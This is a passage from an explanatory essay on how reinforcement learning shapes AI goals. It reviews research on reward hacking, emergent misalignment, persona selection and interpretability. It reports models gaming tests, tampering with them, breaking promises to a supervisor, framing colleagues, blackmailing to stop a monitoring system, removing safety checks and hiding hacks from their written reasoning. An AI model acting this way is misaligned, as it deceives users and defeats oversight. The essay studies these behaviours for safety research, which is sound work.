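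One more precaution turned out to be necessary. A model that learns that graders like a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please the users. So every set of documents gave the grader one preference and a rival, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, the opposite one. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. If *R* is how often a model does something, the measure is

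Δ = logit *R*(grader wants it, rival doesn't) − logit *R*(rival wants it, grader doesn't)

where logit *R* = log [*R* / (1 − *R*)]. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and on a set of short Python tasks it identified the right one each time.

They then applied it to o3 at two points during its RL, again before safety training. In one scenario, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

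| Point in o3's RL | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. By then, the model's honesty depended almost entirely on which behavior it believed would score well.

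The same trend was weaker and varied between tests when the conflict was only about coding style. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices between other pairs of authorities changed relatively little. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

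This is the best evidence so far that RL on a language model can produce a policy that keeps track of who is scoring it, which no Go program does. But it covers only a few settings, most of them coding, and versions of o3 that OpenAI never released. Invented documents are also an imprecise way to change a model's beliefs. On some tasks the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents favoured the grader.

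### Followers, seekers and bundles of habits

The case for expecting check-satisfiers rests partly on the behavioural selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in 2025 and which a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, restates. In this model, RL selects among "cognitive patterns", the pieces of computation that drive behaviour, and favours those whose actions in training lead to their own survival. Three kinds of pattern can survive this way. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. A schemer has a long-term goal and earns reward in order to be deployed with that goal intact. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower aims that happened to be rewarded in training, such as hard-coding test answers or flattering the user.

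All three behave identically in training, cheating wherever it raises their score, but they could behave very differently afterwards. An instruction-follower isn't on the list because it misses 50 available points in the 1,000-task example.

The selection argument is sound as far as it goes, but it describes where training would end if it reached its optimum. A pretrained model that rarely cheats, trained mostly on good checks, may remain an instruction-follower for a long time. The follow-up post concedes that the model also leaves out how an AI's own reflection affects its motives, an objection it credits to Habryka, and that this reflection might even be the dominant cause of those motives.

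The *tirade* post argues that most bad behaviour in everyday use comes from "reward-instilled reflexes" rather than "flexible reward-pursuit". For example, Claude Opus models tend to claim more success than they have achieved. A user can easily get the model to agree that nobody wants this, but it keeps doing it. A model trying to please the user, or even a gullible judge, would stop. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov likewise concluded from an experiment with the open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b that reward had taught a set of hacks rather than a general drive to maximise reward.

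A researcher on the metagaming study replied in the comments that the evidence against this view keeps growing, and cited the experiment with invented documents. The post's author said they already accepted that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, and that the claim was about which situations bring out which behaviour. Their views were by then fairly close. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation, and expect it most where RL has been heaviest.

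Another commenter defended the more hopeful possibility that good RL would naturally produce models that follow instructions. If graders are complicated and training prompts look like real use, the model can't easily guess what will score, and the simplest way to do well is to do what the user wants. This depends on developers making the grading hard to guess.

### Telling the policies apart

Each policy responds to something different, so an experiment could change one thing at a time on tasks unlike those in training.

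| What changes | Instruction-follower | Check-satisfier | Habit-driven policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's belief about what the check rewards | Behaves as before | Does what the new check rewards | Behaves as before |
| The instruction | Does the new task | Behaves as before | Behaves as before |
| Familiar cues, such as the usual place and format of the tests | Behaves as before | Looks for the check elsewhere | Stops using the old trick, or uses it where it no longer works |

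Højmark and colleagues made the change in the first row, and the late o3 model behaved like a check-satisfier. Zhong and colleagues reworded the prompt, which is close to the change in the second row, and got mixed results. Neither study made all three changes to one model. Doing so would be more informative, especially if researchers repeated the experiment on the base model and at several points during RL. A real model would probably give a mixture of answers, and the useful finding would be the proportion of each.

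Even that wouldn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer, since both do what the check rewards while a check is present. One commenter on the toy environment argued that following such an obvious hint is evidence against scheming, because a schemer would avoid exposing itself over a trivial prize. The reply was that a schemer might reasonably expect no consequences, since developers routinely see their models cheat and release them anyway.

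## Fine-tuning experiments on whether rewarded behaviour spreads into character

A language model that learns to cheat on coding tests might cheat only on those tests, or it might become more dishonest in general, including in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers have studied this by training models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then checking how they behave elsewhere.

### Characters as hypotheses

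Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (February 2026) gives a reason to expect bad behaviour to spread. It proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, roughly within the range of those characters. Each training example then acts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. A character that cheats on code may also be subversive or malicious, and those traits would affect its behaviour in other situations.

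This is the same Bayesian reasoning as for the KL-penalised optimum, applied to characters instead of single behaviours. Suppose the model can play three types of assistant character, and developers train it on programs in which the assistant has added a security flaw that nobody asked for. Each example multiplies a character's weight by the probability that this character would have written it, and rescaling makes the weights add up to 1 again.

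| Character | Starting weight | Chance of adding the flaw unasked | Weight after one example | Weight after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 0.980 | 0.01 | 0.695 | Almost 0 |
| Careless programmer | 0.019 | 0.20 | 0.270 | 0.16 |
| Malicious programmer | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.84 |

The malicious programmer starts with a probability of one in a thousand but becomes the most likely of the three after five examples, because it adds flaws more reliably than the careless one. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

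If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a security lesson, all three characters would write it about equally often and the weights would barely change. The theory therefore predicts that asking for the bad behaviour during training, a technique called inoculation prompting, will keep it from spreading. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and one learning to play a bully in a school play.

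A Go network that starts from random weights has no characters to select, because it has never been trained on human text. If its scoring rule had a flaw, it would learn from reward to exploit that flaw, but the exploit would not be linked to lying or malice. If the theory is right, such links make language models more worrying than game agents in one way, but they also let developers influence what a model learns by changing what an example implies about the Assistant.

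Anthropic is confident that the theory describes an important part of how current assistants behave, but unsure how complete it is or whether it will hold up as reward training grows. The three-character example treats each character as fixed, but training could instead teach the careful assistant to add flaws without changing the rest of its character. Most of the experiments can be read as tests of which happens.

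### Imitating flawed code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues first reported and named emergent misalignment in 2025. The term means broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow flaw. They fine-tuned GPT-4o with supervised learning on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability and didn't mention it. The resulting model gave malicious advice on unrelated matters, acted deceptively, and claimed that humans should be enslaved.

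Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment and extended it beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set, then asked the copies 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour. They counted a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

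Training on wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. That might be because subtle errors look more like deliberate deception. It might also be because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical replies, which the team counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

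Further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to stop the model trained on insecure code from giving misaligned answers. This suggests that the earlier fine-tuning had not erased its original character.

Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking more directly in *School of Reward Hacks*. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, they fine-tuned models on toy conversations in which the assistant games the way its work is scored, and many of the tasks did not involve computers. The models went on to hack unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones, and did so more flagrantly. Some, but not all, also became misaligned in ways unrelated to scoring.

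Both studies taught bad behaviour by imitation, whereas RL can only reinforce answers that the model itself wrote, so they are weak evidence about what reward does. In the three-character example, about 70% of the model's first flawed programs would come from the careful assistant, which rarely adds flaws but is by far the most common character. Rewarding those programs might therefore teach the careful assistant a bad habit before any other character could take over.

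### Rewarding bad advice and rewarding hacks

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also ran the experiment with RL. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in text before answering, with a grader model that rewarded inaccurate answers about health, law, car maintenance or code. They rewarded comparison models for accurate answers. The models rewarded for inaccurate answers became increasingly misaligned as training went on. They also became less coherent, so the team tested each one at the last point before more than 5% of its answers stopped making sense.

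This result rules out the simple explanation that emergent misalignment comes only from copying the attitude of the model that wrote the training data. That could have happened in the imitation experiments, where a language model prompted to be wrong wrote thousands of detailed bad answers. In RL, the model receives only a number for each answer. Wang and colleagues concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Some models' written reasoning supports this, because it occasionally referred to playing a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona".

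The RL effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that OpenAI had trained without safety data. In the imitation experiments with GPT-4o, removing safety training made no such difference. Wang and colleagues suggested that the starting model matters more in RL because it generates the data it is trained on. If so, the sampling argument also applies to character.

However, a grader that rewards bad medical advice is directly rewarding harm to the user. Cheating on a coding test is less serious, and a grader is far more likely to reward it by accident. Wang and colleagues studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned during RL to tamper with its tests, and did so about 80% of the time by the end of training. A second copy, trained on the same programming tasks with a stricter grader, almost never cheated. Both copies scored 0% on the 44-question test.

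The cheating copy did differ in other ways. It was more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have, and to remove a safety check that got in the way of its task. Copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned by imitation on 6,000 examples of test-cheating also scored 0% on the main test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight. So cheating on tests had effects outside coding, but they were similar to the cheating itself (claiming success dishonestly, getting round a check) and didn't include the general malice that bad advice produced. Since the cheating copy and the copy it was compared with differed only in their grader, this is good evidence that rewarding hacks causes some spread.

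### The British reproduction

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack rewards in its own coding environments became broadly misaligned on unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't check whether the result was general because the environments and model weights are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced the experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute with open models and code.

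They trained four models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, on programming problems whose scoring had three known loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In the other, they first fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the loopholes, and then ran RL without mentioning the loopholes in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues later used the same kind of document to change their models' beliefs about the grader.

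All four models learned to hack when the prompt described the loopholes. After training on the documents, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers then gave the models six tests of misalignment. In one, the model is a trading assistant whose programme will expand if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules, and it can fabricate the violation. In another, it could use information it has for blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor it.

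| Run | Framed a colleague | Acted against the monitoring system | Misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions | Average of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 2.5% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt, no KL penalty | 27% | 7% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
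| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt, no KL penalty | 4% | 18% | 1.3% | 4.1% |

These are among the most misaligned runs, and Golechha and colleagues stress that they didn't see consistently high misalignment across models or tests. Most of the average in the first row comes from the test about framing a colleague, and the other five tests average 2.4%. Scores barely changed on the general questions that had revealed misalignment in the GPT-4o models. If the models had become malicious in character, they should have shown misalignment more evenly across the tests, so the pattern looks more like a few specific weaknesses than a new personality.

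Olmo 7B also drifted towards misalignment in the baseline run, which used the same RL with the loopholes closed, so its increase is less certain than it looks from the raw figures. The documents raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any RL. When the researchers trained Olmo 32B by imitation to replicate the insecure-code experiment, its average misalignment score rose by only about 4 percentage points, so open models may be less prone to this effect than GPT-4o.

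The team also noticed that with a higher KL penalty, and possibly because of it, models more often tried to solve the problem honestly in their reasoning and then submitted a hack anyway. One plausible cause is that the reasoning makes up most of the text, so a model can keep the penalty low by changing only its final answer. The researchers suggested that this mismatch might explain why misalignment was lower in some runs, because a model that hacks without reasoning about it may only have memorised the hack.

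The researchers don't firmly claim this, since it rests on two comparisons without repeated runs. Their scores also give little support for the link to misalignment. Olmo 7B with hints in the prompt averaged 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% with the highest penalty they reported for it. The result matters more for monitoring, because a developer who relied on the model's written reasoning could miss the hacking.

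### Reward alone

In these open-model runs, the models read about the loopholes before or during training. Yudelson and Ivanov instead trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b purely by RL, without invented documents or hints, on a varied set of coding environments with exploitable scoring. They designed many of the environments so that no single memorised trick would work everywhere. They introduced the environments in stages, to help the models find their first hacks, and used no KL penalty.

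Both models learned to hack. GPT-OSS typically worked on the real problem first, then wrote something like "let's cheat" and looked for a way around the tests. Kimi never wrote that it was cheating. The hacking partly carried over to new settings. Both models hacked more than their untrained versions on ImpossibleBench, on Taylor and colleagues' tasks, and in a chess environment where a player can win by cheating.

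The exploiting behaviour carried over less than the researchers expected. In unfamiliar environments, the trained models tended to try the first exploit they came up with and then stop. In one maze task, they could have found the scoring code by looking through the files, but they usually didn't look. On the few occasions when they found it, they exploited it.

The models' character hardly changed. Misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions stayed around 1%, and long automated conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour showed no significant difference between GPT-OSS before and after training. Scores on the six tests from Anthropic's study stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes acted against the monitoring system, which it had also done before training.

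Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment. Partway through training, they added a prompt that described reward hacking as profoundly unsafe and the mark of a broken model. According to the persona theory, hacking despite this prompt is strong evidence of bad character. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, and the other tests still showed no change. But this test is weaker than it seems, because the models had already learned to hack before the prompt was added and never mentioned it in their transcripts. They may have been hacking out of habit without considering the warning, so the result may be little evidence of how knowingly defying it would affect a model's character.

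### Why the results differ

The RL studies differ in several ways and measure misalignment with different tests, so only their broad pattern can be compared. The table also includes *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on coding puzzles adapted from ImpossibleBench.

| Study | What earned reward | What the model read about the hacks | Broad misalignment |
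|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, o3-mini | Bad advice or insecure code | Nothing reported | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, o3-mini family | Cheating on tests | Nothing reported | None on the main test, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Golechha and colleagues | Three kinds of hack | Hints or invented documents | Uneven, mostly in two scenarios |
| Jose and Stastny | A few kinds of hack | Hints, with or without invented documents | Yes, and more with documents |
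| Yudelson and Ivanov | Many kinds of hack | Nothing | Almost none |

The two runs where models learned to hack without reading about it showed little or no broad misalignment, which supports the idea that this misalignment depends on documents or hints about hacking. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait that it associates with malicious characters. A model that finds its own hacks may learn them only as useful techniques.

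Jose and Stastny tested something close to this. When they trained Llama with hints in the prompt, its misalignment rose as it learned to hack, but did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. They then gave other copies about 56,000 invented documents that described hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. Those copies spoke well of hacking, defended it in debate and rated their own hacks more favourably, but after RL they were more misaligned than the copies without documents. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

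So documents can amplify the spread, even when they argue for the opposite. They aren't necessary, because hints were enough for Llama, and the report of the bad-advice experiment on o3-mini mentions neither documents nor hints. The explanation also doesn't easily account for GPT-OSS, which wrote "let's cheat" without any help. It evidently had the concept of cheating and applied it to itself, but its character didn't change.

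A further experiment by Jose and Stastny gives the persona theory better support. They wrote roughly 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model didn't have. Neither the documents nor the hacking alone changed the model's moral reasoning much, but a model that went through both reasoned about ethical dilemmas in terms of consequences significantly more often. The trait that came with hacking depended on what the model had read about hackers, which a theory of reward as pure reinforcement wouldn't predict.

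**Variety of hacks.** The British study used three tricks, while Yudelson and Ivanov's environments called for many. They suggest that a model rewarded for repeating one or two tricks might come to treat itself as a reward hacker, whereas varied training might produce a set of separate techniques. But they concede that they came up with this explanation after the fact, having expected varied hacks to spread more. It also fits poorly with the theory, since cheating in many ways ought to be stronger evidence of a dishonest character than repeating one trick. Nobody has yet varied the number of hacks while keeping everything else fixed.

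**Choice of model.** GPT-OSS 120b showed only a minimal increase in misalignment in the British study when the prompt described the hacks, and almost none in Yudelson and Ivanov's. It can still become misaligned, since both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models did when they were fine-tuned by imitation, as Betley and colleagues had done. It may be harder to shift by RL because OpenAI had already given it full post-training, whereas the British team started from Olmo checkpoints that had not yet had most of their post-training. The weaker effect of RL on the safety-trained o3-mini is consistent with this. A model with a settled assistant character mostly samples answers in that character, so reward has little else to reinforce.

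**Weak training.** Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that their RL may have been too short or badly tuned, especially for Kimi. Length alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Llama became misaligned after a single pass of 24 steps with four problems each. Longer training on the same hacks might also add little. Jose and Stastny point out that once every answer in a group is a successful hack, every advantage is near zero and the model stops learning. In their runs with documents, misalignment stayed flat after that.

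Of these explanations, the starting model has the most support, since the o3-mini comparison varied it directly. What the model has read about hacking has the next most. The published record may also overstate how often hacking spreads. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post said that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding hacks had failed and were never published.

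### Could the theory explain the opposite result?

In the online discussion of the persona selection model, one critic argued that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless or untrained, and very few are malicious. If GPT-4o had stayed friendly after training on insecure code, the theory's supporters could have said it had correctly inferred that the programmer was well-meaning but sloppy. The critic wanted surprising predictions made before the results were known.

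In the three-character example, if the careless programmer adds the flaw half the time and the malicious one only a fifth of the time, perhaps because it prefers to hide, the careless programmer has over 99.9% of the weight after five examples. Nobody has measured these probabilities inside a real model, so a supporter can choose them to fit the outcome.

One of the theory's proposers replied that the training examples didn't look like ordinary sloppiness. In each one, a user asks for help finishing a program and the assistant inserts a vulnerability for no apparent reason, which in human writing is associated with malice or sarcasm more than with good intentions. The critic argued that plenty of real programmers take similar shortcuts, and that the many careless programmers should still outweigh the few malicious ones. The proposer answered that the theory only requires malicious behaviour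 to become more common than before training, which it did, and that such behaviour remains rare even in the affected models.

That reply answers the charge of contradiction, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. After thousands of examples, a strict Bayesian learner would put almost all its probability on one character, and the trained models come nowhere near that. The proposer also said that a friendly GPT-4o would not have been strong evidence against the theory, though it would have been absurd to call it evidence in favour.

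Another experiment by Betley and colleagues gave the proposer a better case. They trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by saying that the United States had 38 states. A supporter could hardly have claimed the opposite result as a success, and the critic conceded that this example was harder to explain away. The proposer added that emergent misalignment had persuaded sceptics, including him, to take personas seriously, so they hadn't searched for evidence to fit a theory they already held.

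Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software projects, with requests written to match. Across their human-written datasets, the safety-trained model became misaligned only when it had also become noticeably incoherent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues similarly reported that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment in four open models, but artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did.

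The critic was therefore probably right about ordinary insecure code, which mostly reflects carelessness and doesn't make a model malicious. The proposer was probably right that the artificial examples looked worse. Both results fit the theory if the effect depends on what an example implies about its author, although the artificial answers may also differ from human writing in ways unrelated to motive.

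Jose and Stastny's documents about consequences come closer to the advance prediction the critic asked for, because the researchers chose the trait themselves and then found it after RL. The same kind of prediction failed for their documents in praise of hacking. The model said it accepted the new view of hacking, but RL still made it misaligned. Jose and Stastny suspect that a few hundred million words of new text can't undo an association formed over a far larger body of pretraining text. They may be right, but the theory gives no way to predict how much text would be enough.

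Yudelson and Ivanov's result is even harder for the theory to explain, because their models cheated often and in many ways without becoming worse in other respects. One commenter suggested that recent pretraining text contains many accounts of coding agents that cheat but are otherwise harmless, so a model that learns to cheat moves towards that character instead of a malicious one. The commenter thought this might apply to Kimi but probably not to GPT-OSS, whose character changed just as little.

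## What the inside of the networks shows about human and alien concepts

According to the persona theory, a language model connects cheating with a type of character, but the model's behaviour is only indirect evidence of this connection. Researchers can also look for concepts in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Whether those concepts are ones people already have matters for goals as well as for skill. If training by reward builds goals out of familiar concepts, developers have some chance of finding and checking them, but a goal built from concepts nobody has a word for would be much harder to notice.

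### Probes, features and interventions

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a human concept from a network's activations. For example, they can record the activations for 100,000 chess positions and look for a weighted sum of those activations that predicts whether the player can capture the opponent's queen. If the probe predicts this accurately on new positions, and does better than a probe given only the raw board, the network has computed that information and stored it in an easily readable form. But the network may not use the information, and the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the concept. Probes also find only the concepts that researchers think to look for.

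A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the original network's activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers don't need to list concepts in advance. They name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active, so the name is their interpretation. The dictionary may also miss part of what the original network does.

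Neither method shows by itself that a concept affects behaviour. To test that, researchers add, remove or swap a pattern in the activations and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the concept.

### Chess concepts without human games

It is no surprise to find human concepts in a network that has read human text. AlphaZero is a better test of whether they appear without it, because it learned chess only from its own games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during a million training steps. Some of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose designers wrote its rules for judging a position by hand. The team wrote another 116 concepts, such as forks and pins. For concepts with a numerical value, they scored each probe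 by

*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

Early in training, probes could extract little information about Stockfish's overall score for a position from the network's activations. From 64,000 steps on, probes of the middle layers predicted the score with an *r*² above 0.75. Many other concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Probes detected the threat of checkmate by the opponent with increasing accuracy from layer to layer, so the network took account of the opponent's next move before any search began. A second training run produced the same pattern.

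The team also approximated AlphaZero's estimate of who would win with a weighted sum of human concepts. Early in training, most of the weight was on material, the value of the pieces on the board. King safety and piece mobility became important only later. This resembles the order in which people are taught chess, although the team found that the network's openings did not retrace the history of human play.

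The match was incomplete. Probes did badly on several concepts about pawns, perhaps because each probe could use only a few activations and there are many pawns to track. Stockfish's measure of material imbalance became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 steps, which fits earlier suggestions that AlphaZero weighs material differently. Among the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score, there were 12 where the probe scored White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all of them White could take Black's queen. Most were probably positions halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish searches to the end of an exchange, so its scoring rule doesn't need to account for unfinished ones, but AlphaZero's network sometimes has to evaluate a position in the middle of one.

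McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure only correlation. Their test positions also came from human games, so the probes are less informative about the unusual positions AlphaZero reaches in self-play. Still, their results are strong evidence that a network can learn many human concepts without human data, at least where the game's rules make those concepts useful. AlphaGo Zero similarly rediscovered professional corner sequences in Go.

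### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack, which probing for known concepts can't find. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero's activations, filtered them for novelty, and represented each one by prototypes, which are chess positions paired with AlphaZero's solutions. Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve such positions before and after studying the prototypes, and all four improved.

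In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) present the human study as a preliminary proof of concept. It had only four players, and practice on an unusual type of puzzle could account for part of their gain. The study also can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable, because the method produces only those that researchers managed to extract and illustrate.

Still, it makes the division between human and alien concepts less sharp. Some of what AlphaZero learned was new to the world's strongest players, yet they could apparently learn it from examples, without a verbal definition. An unfamiliar concept need not be dangerous either. AlphaZero's concerned only how to win at chess, the goal its designers intended.

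### A plan inside a puzzle-solving agent

AlphaZero's planning is easy to see because a separate search program does it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in an agent that had no search program and no built-in model of its game, Sokoban. In the version they used, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, which can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network performs three rounds of computation before every move, and they trained it for 250 million steps.

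The researchers guessed that the agent might plan square by square. For each square, one concept was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Another was the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. A probe for one square chose among five answers (up, down, left, right or never) using only the 32 activations at the matching place in the network. It had 160 adjustable weights, so it had little capacity to work out a plan by itself. It did far better than a probe given the board instead of the activations.

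Across the whole grid, the answers formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the plan first followed an obvious but blocked route, then changed to a longer one. Parts of a plan grew forward from a box, backward from a target, or in several places at once. When the researchers altered these representations, the agent formed and carried out the altered plan, so the plans affected what it did.

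A human player would not name the square-by-square concepts, and the network developed its plan in a different way from the search methods that programmers usually give game agents. But a person can easily read the plan as a set of arrows once somebody has guessed the right concepts.

This evidence is about how the network reaches its goal, not about the goal itself. Every Sokoban level has the same goal, so the network never needed to represent it separately from the habits that achieve it. When Langosco and colleagues looked for a goal inside their CoinRun agent, they found no clear sign that the coin mattered to the agent.

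### What reward changes in a language model

For language models, the useful comparison is between the network before and after RL. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for two Qwen base models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. The team, which is different from the one that trained Odysseus to play Super Mario Land, trained one copy of each base model by outcome-based RL and another by supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's full reasoning, using the same mathematical data.

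They compared the copies with a sparse crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that builds a single dictionary for two or more models at once. Each feature has a separate strength in each model. For a base model and a tuned one, the measure of how far a feature belongs to the tuned model is

(strength in tuned model) / (strength in base model + strength in tuned model)

A feature that both models share equally scores 0.5, and one that exists only in the tuned model scores 1. After both supervised fine-tuning and RL, most features scored near 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning also produced a substantial number above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and made other features almost exclusive to the base model. RL produced very few features at either extreme. The same contrast appeared in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

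However, RL did change the network. The team ranked features by how specific they were to the tuned model and compared the top 50 across five checkpoints. The supervised model's list settled early, while the RL model's list barely overlapped from one checkpoint to the next until near the end of training.

Shi and colleagues then looked for features that might explain why training on mathematics helped elsewhere. They kept the features that, in all five of their general tests, were more active in the RL model on questions it answered correctly and the base model got wrong. This left 50 features in the 4-billion-parameter model. They set these to zero in the RL model and, separately, forced them to a high value in the base model.

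| Test | Accuracy of base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After RL | RL model's gained answers lost with features at zero | Base model's wrong answers corrected with features forced high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 23.6% | 25.8% | 27.2% | 46.2% | 36.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% | 43.9% | 36.0% |
| HeadQA | 31.7% | 31.2% | 32.7% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| SciQ | 78.5% | 51.8% | 89.5% | 14.0% | 38.0% |
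| ARC-Challenge | 36.0% | 34.4% | 39.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The researchers conclude that the base model already had the necessary knowledge but didn't normally activate it. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that RL changed the preferred token at only about 4% of positions.

The intervention results are weaker than they look because the tests are multiple-choice, mostly with four options. A model that abandons a wrong answer and picks at random among the other three will be right a third of the time, and forcing the features high did about that well on three of the five tests. On OpenBookQA, both the base model and the RL model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the correct answers that RL had apparently taught the model may have been lucky guesses. CommonsenseQA is better evidence, since RL raised accuracy by 30 points and each question has five options.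 The team also saw effects in the same directions on two tests it had not used to choose the features. These results make it reasonable to accept that the features matter, but not that they are a general switch for reasoning.

The comparison of dictionaries is more solid, but the researchers note that a crosscoder may miss important structure. Their training run was also short, with the five checkpoints spread over a single pass through the data, so it shows more about how RL begins to change a network than about what thousands more steps would do.

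### Villains from the training text

If RL and fine-tuning mostly turn existing features up or down, it matters what those features are. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of GPT-4o's base model as it processed its pretraining text, then looked for the features behind emergent misalignment. They called the one that most strongly steered the original model towards misalignment the "toxic persona" feature.

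In the pretraining text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded strongly to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, especially those that try to replace the assistant with another character. So fine-tuning on bad car-maintenance advice had increased the activity of a feature that the network had already learned in pretraining.

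The method somewhat favours that conclusion, because a dictionary learned from the base model can describe a fine-tuned model only with the base model's features and would miss any that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder avoids this limitation because it learns from both models. But the steering result holds whether or not other features also changed, since adding this feature was enough to make the original model misbehave.

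Vetter and colleagues found a similar pattern in four open models. Training that caused misalignment amplified features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and suppressed features related to safety and to the assistant's identity. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models back to nearly its original level. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text that activated the same features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This match makes a human origin very plausible, though it doesn't prove that those stories created the features.

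These are familiar human concepts, such as that of a villain, and they are the ones that produce malicious behaviour. Finding a familiar concept inside a network is therefore weak evidence about whether the network's goal is benign. Nor does an unfamiliar concept imply harm, since chess players had no names for some of AlphaZero's concepts, and those were harmless. Researchers do have a better chance of detecting a human concept, because they know roughly what to look for and can recognise it.

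### Words a model is ready to use

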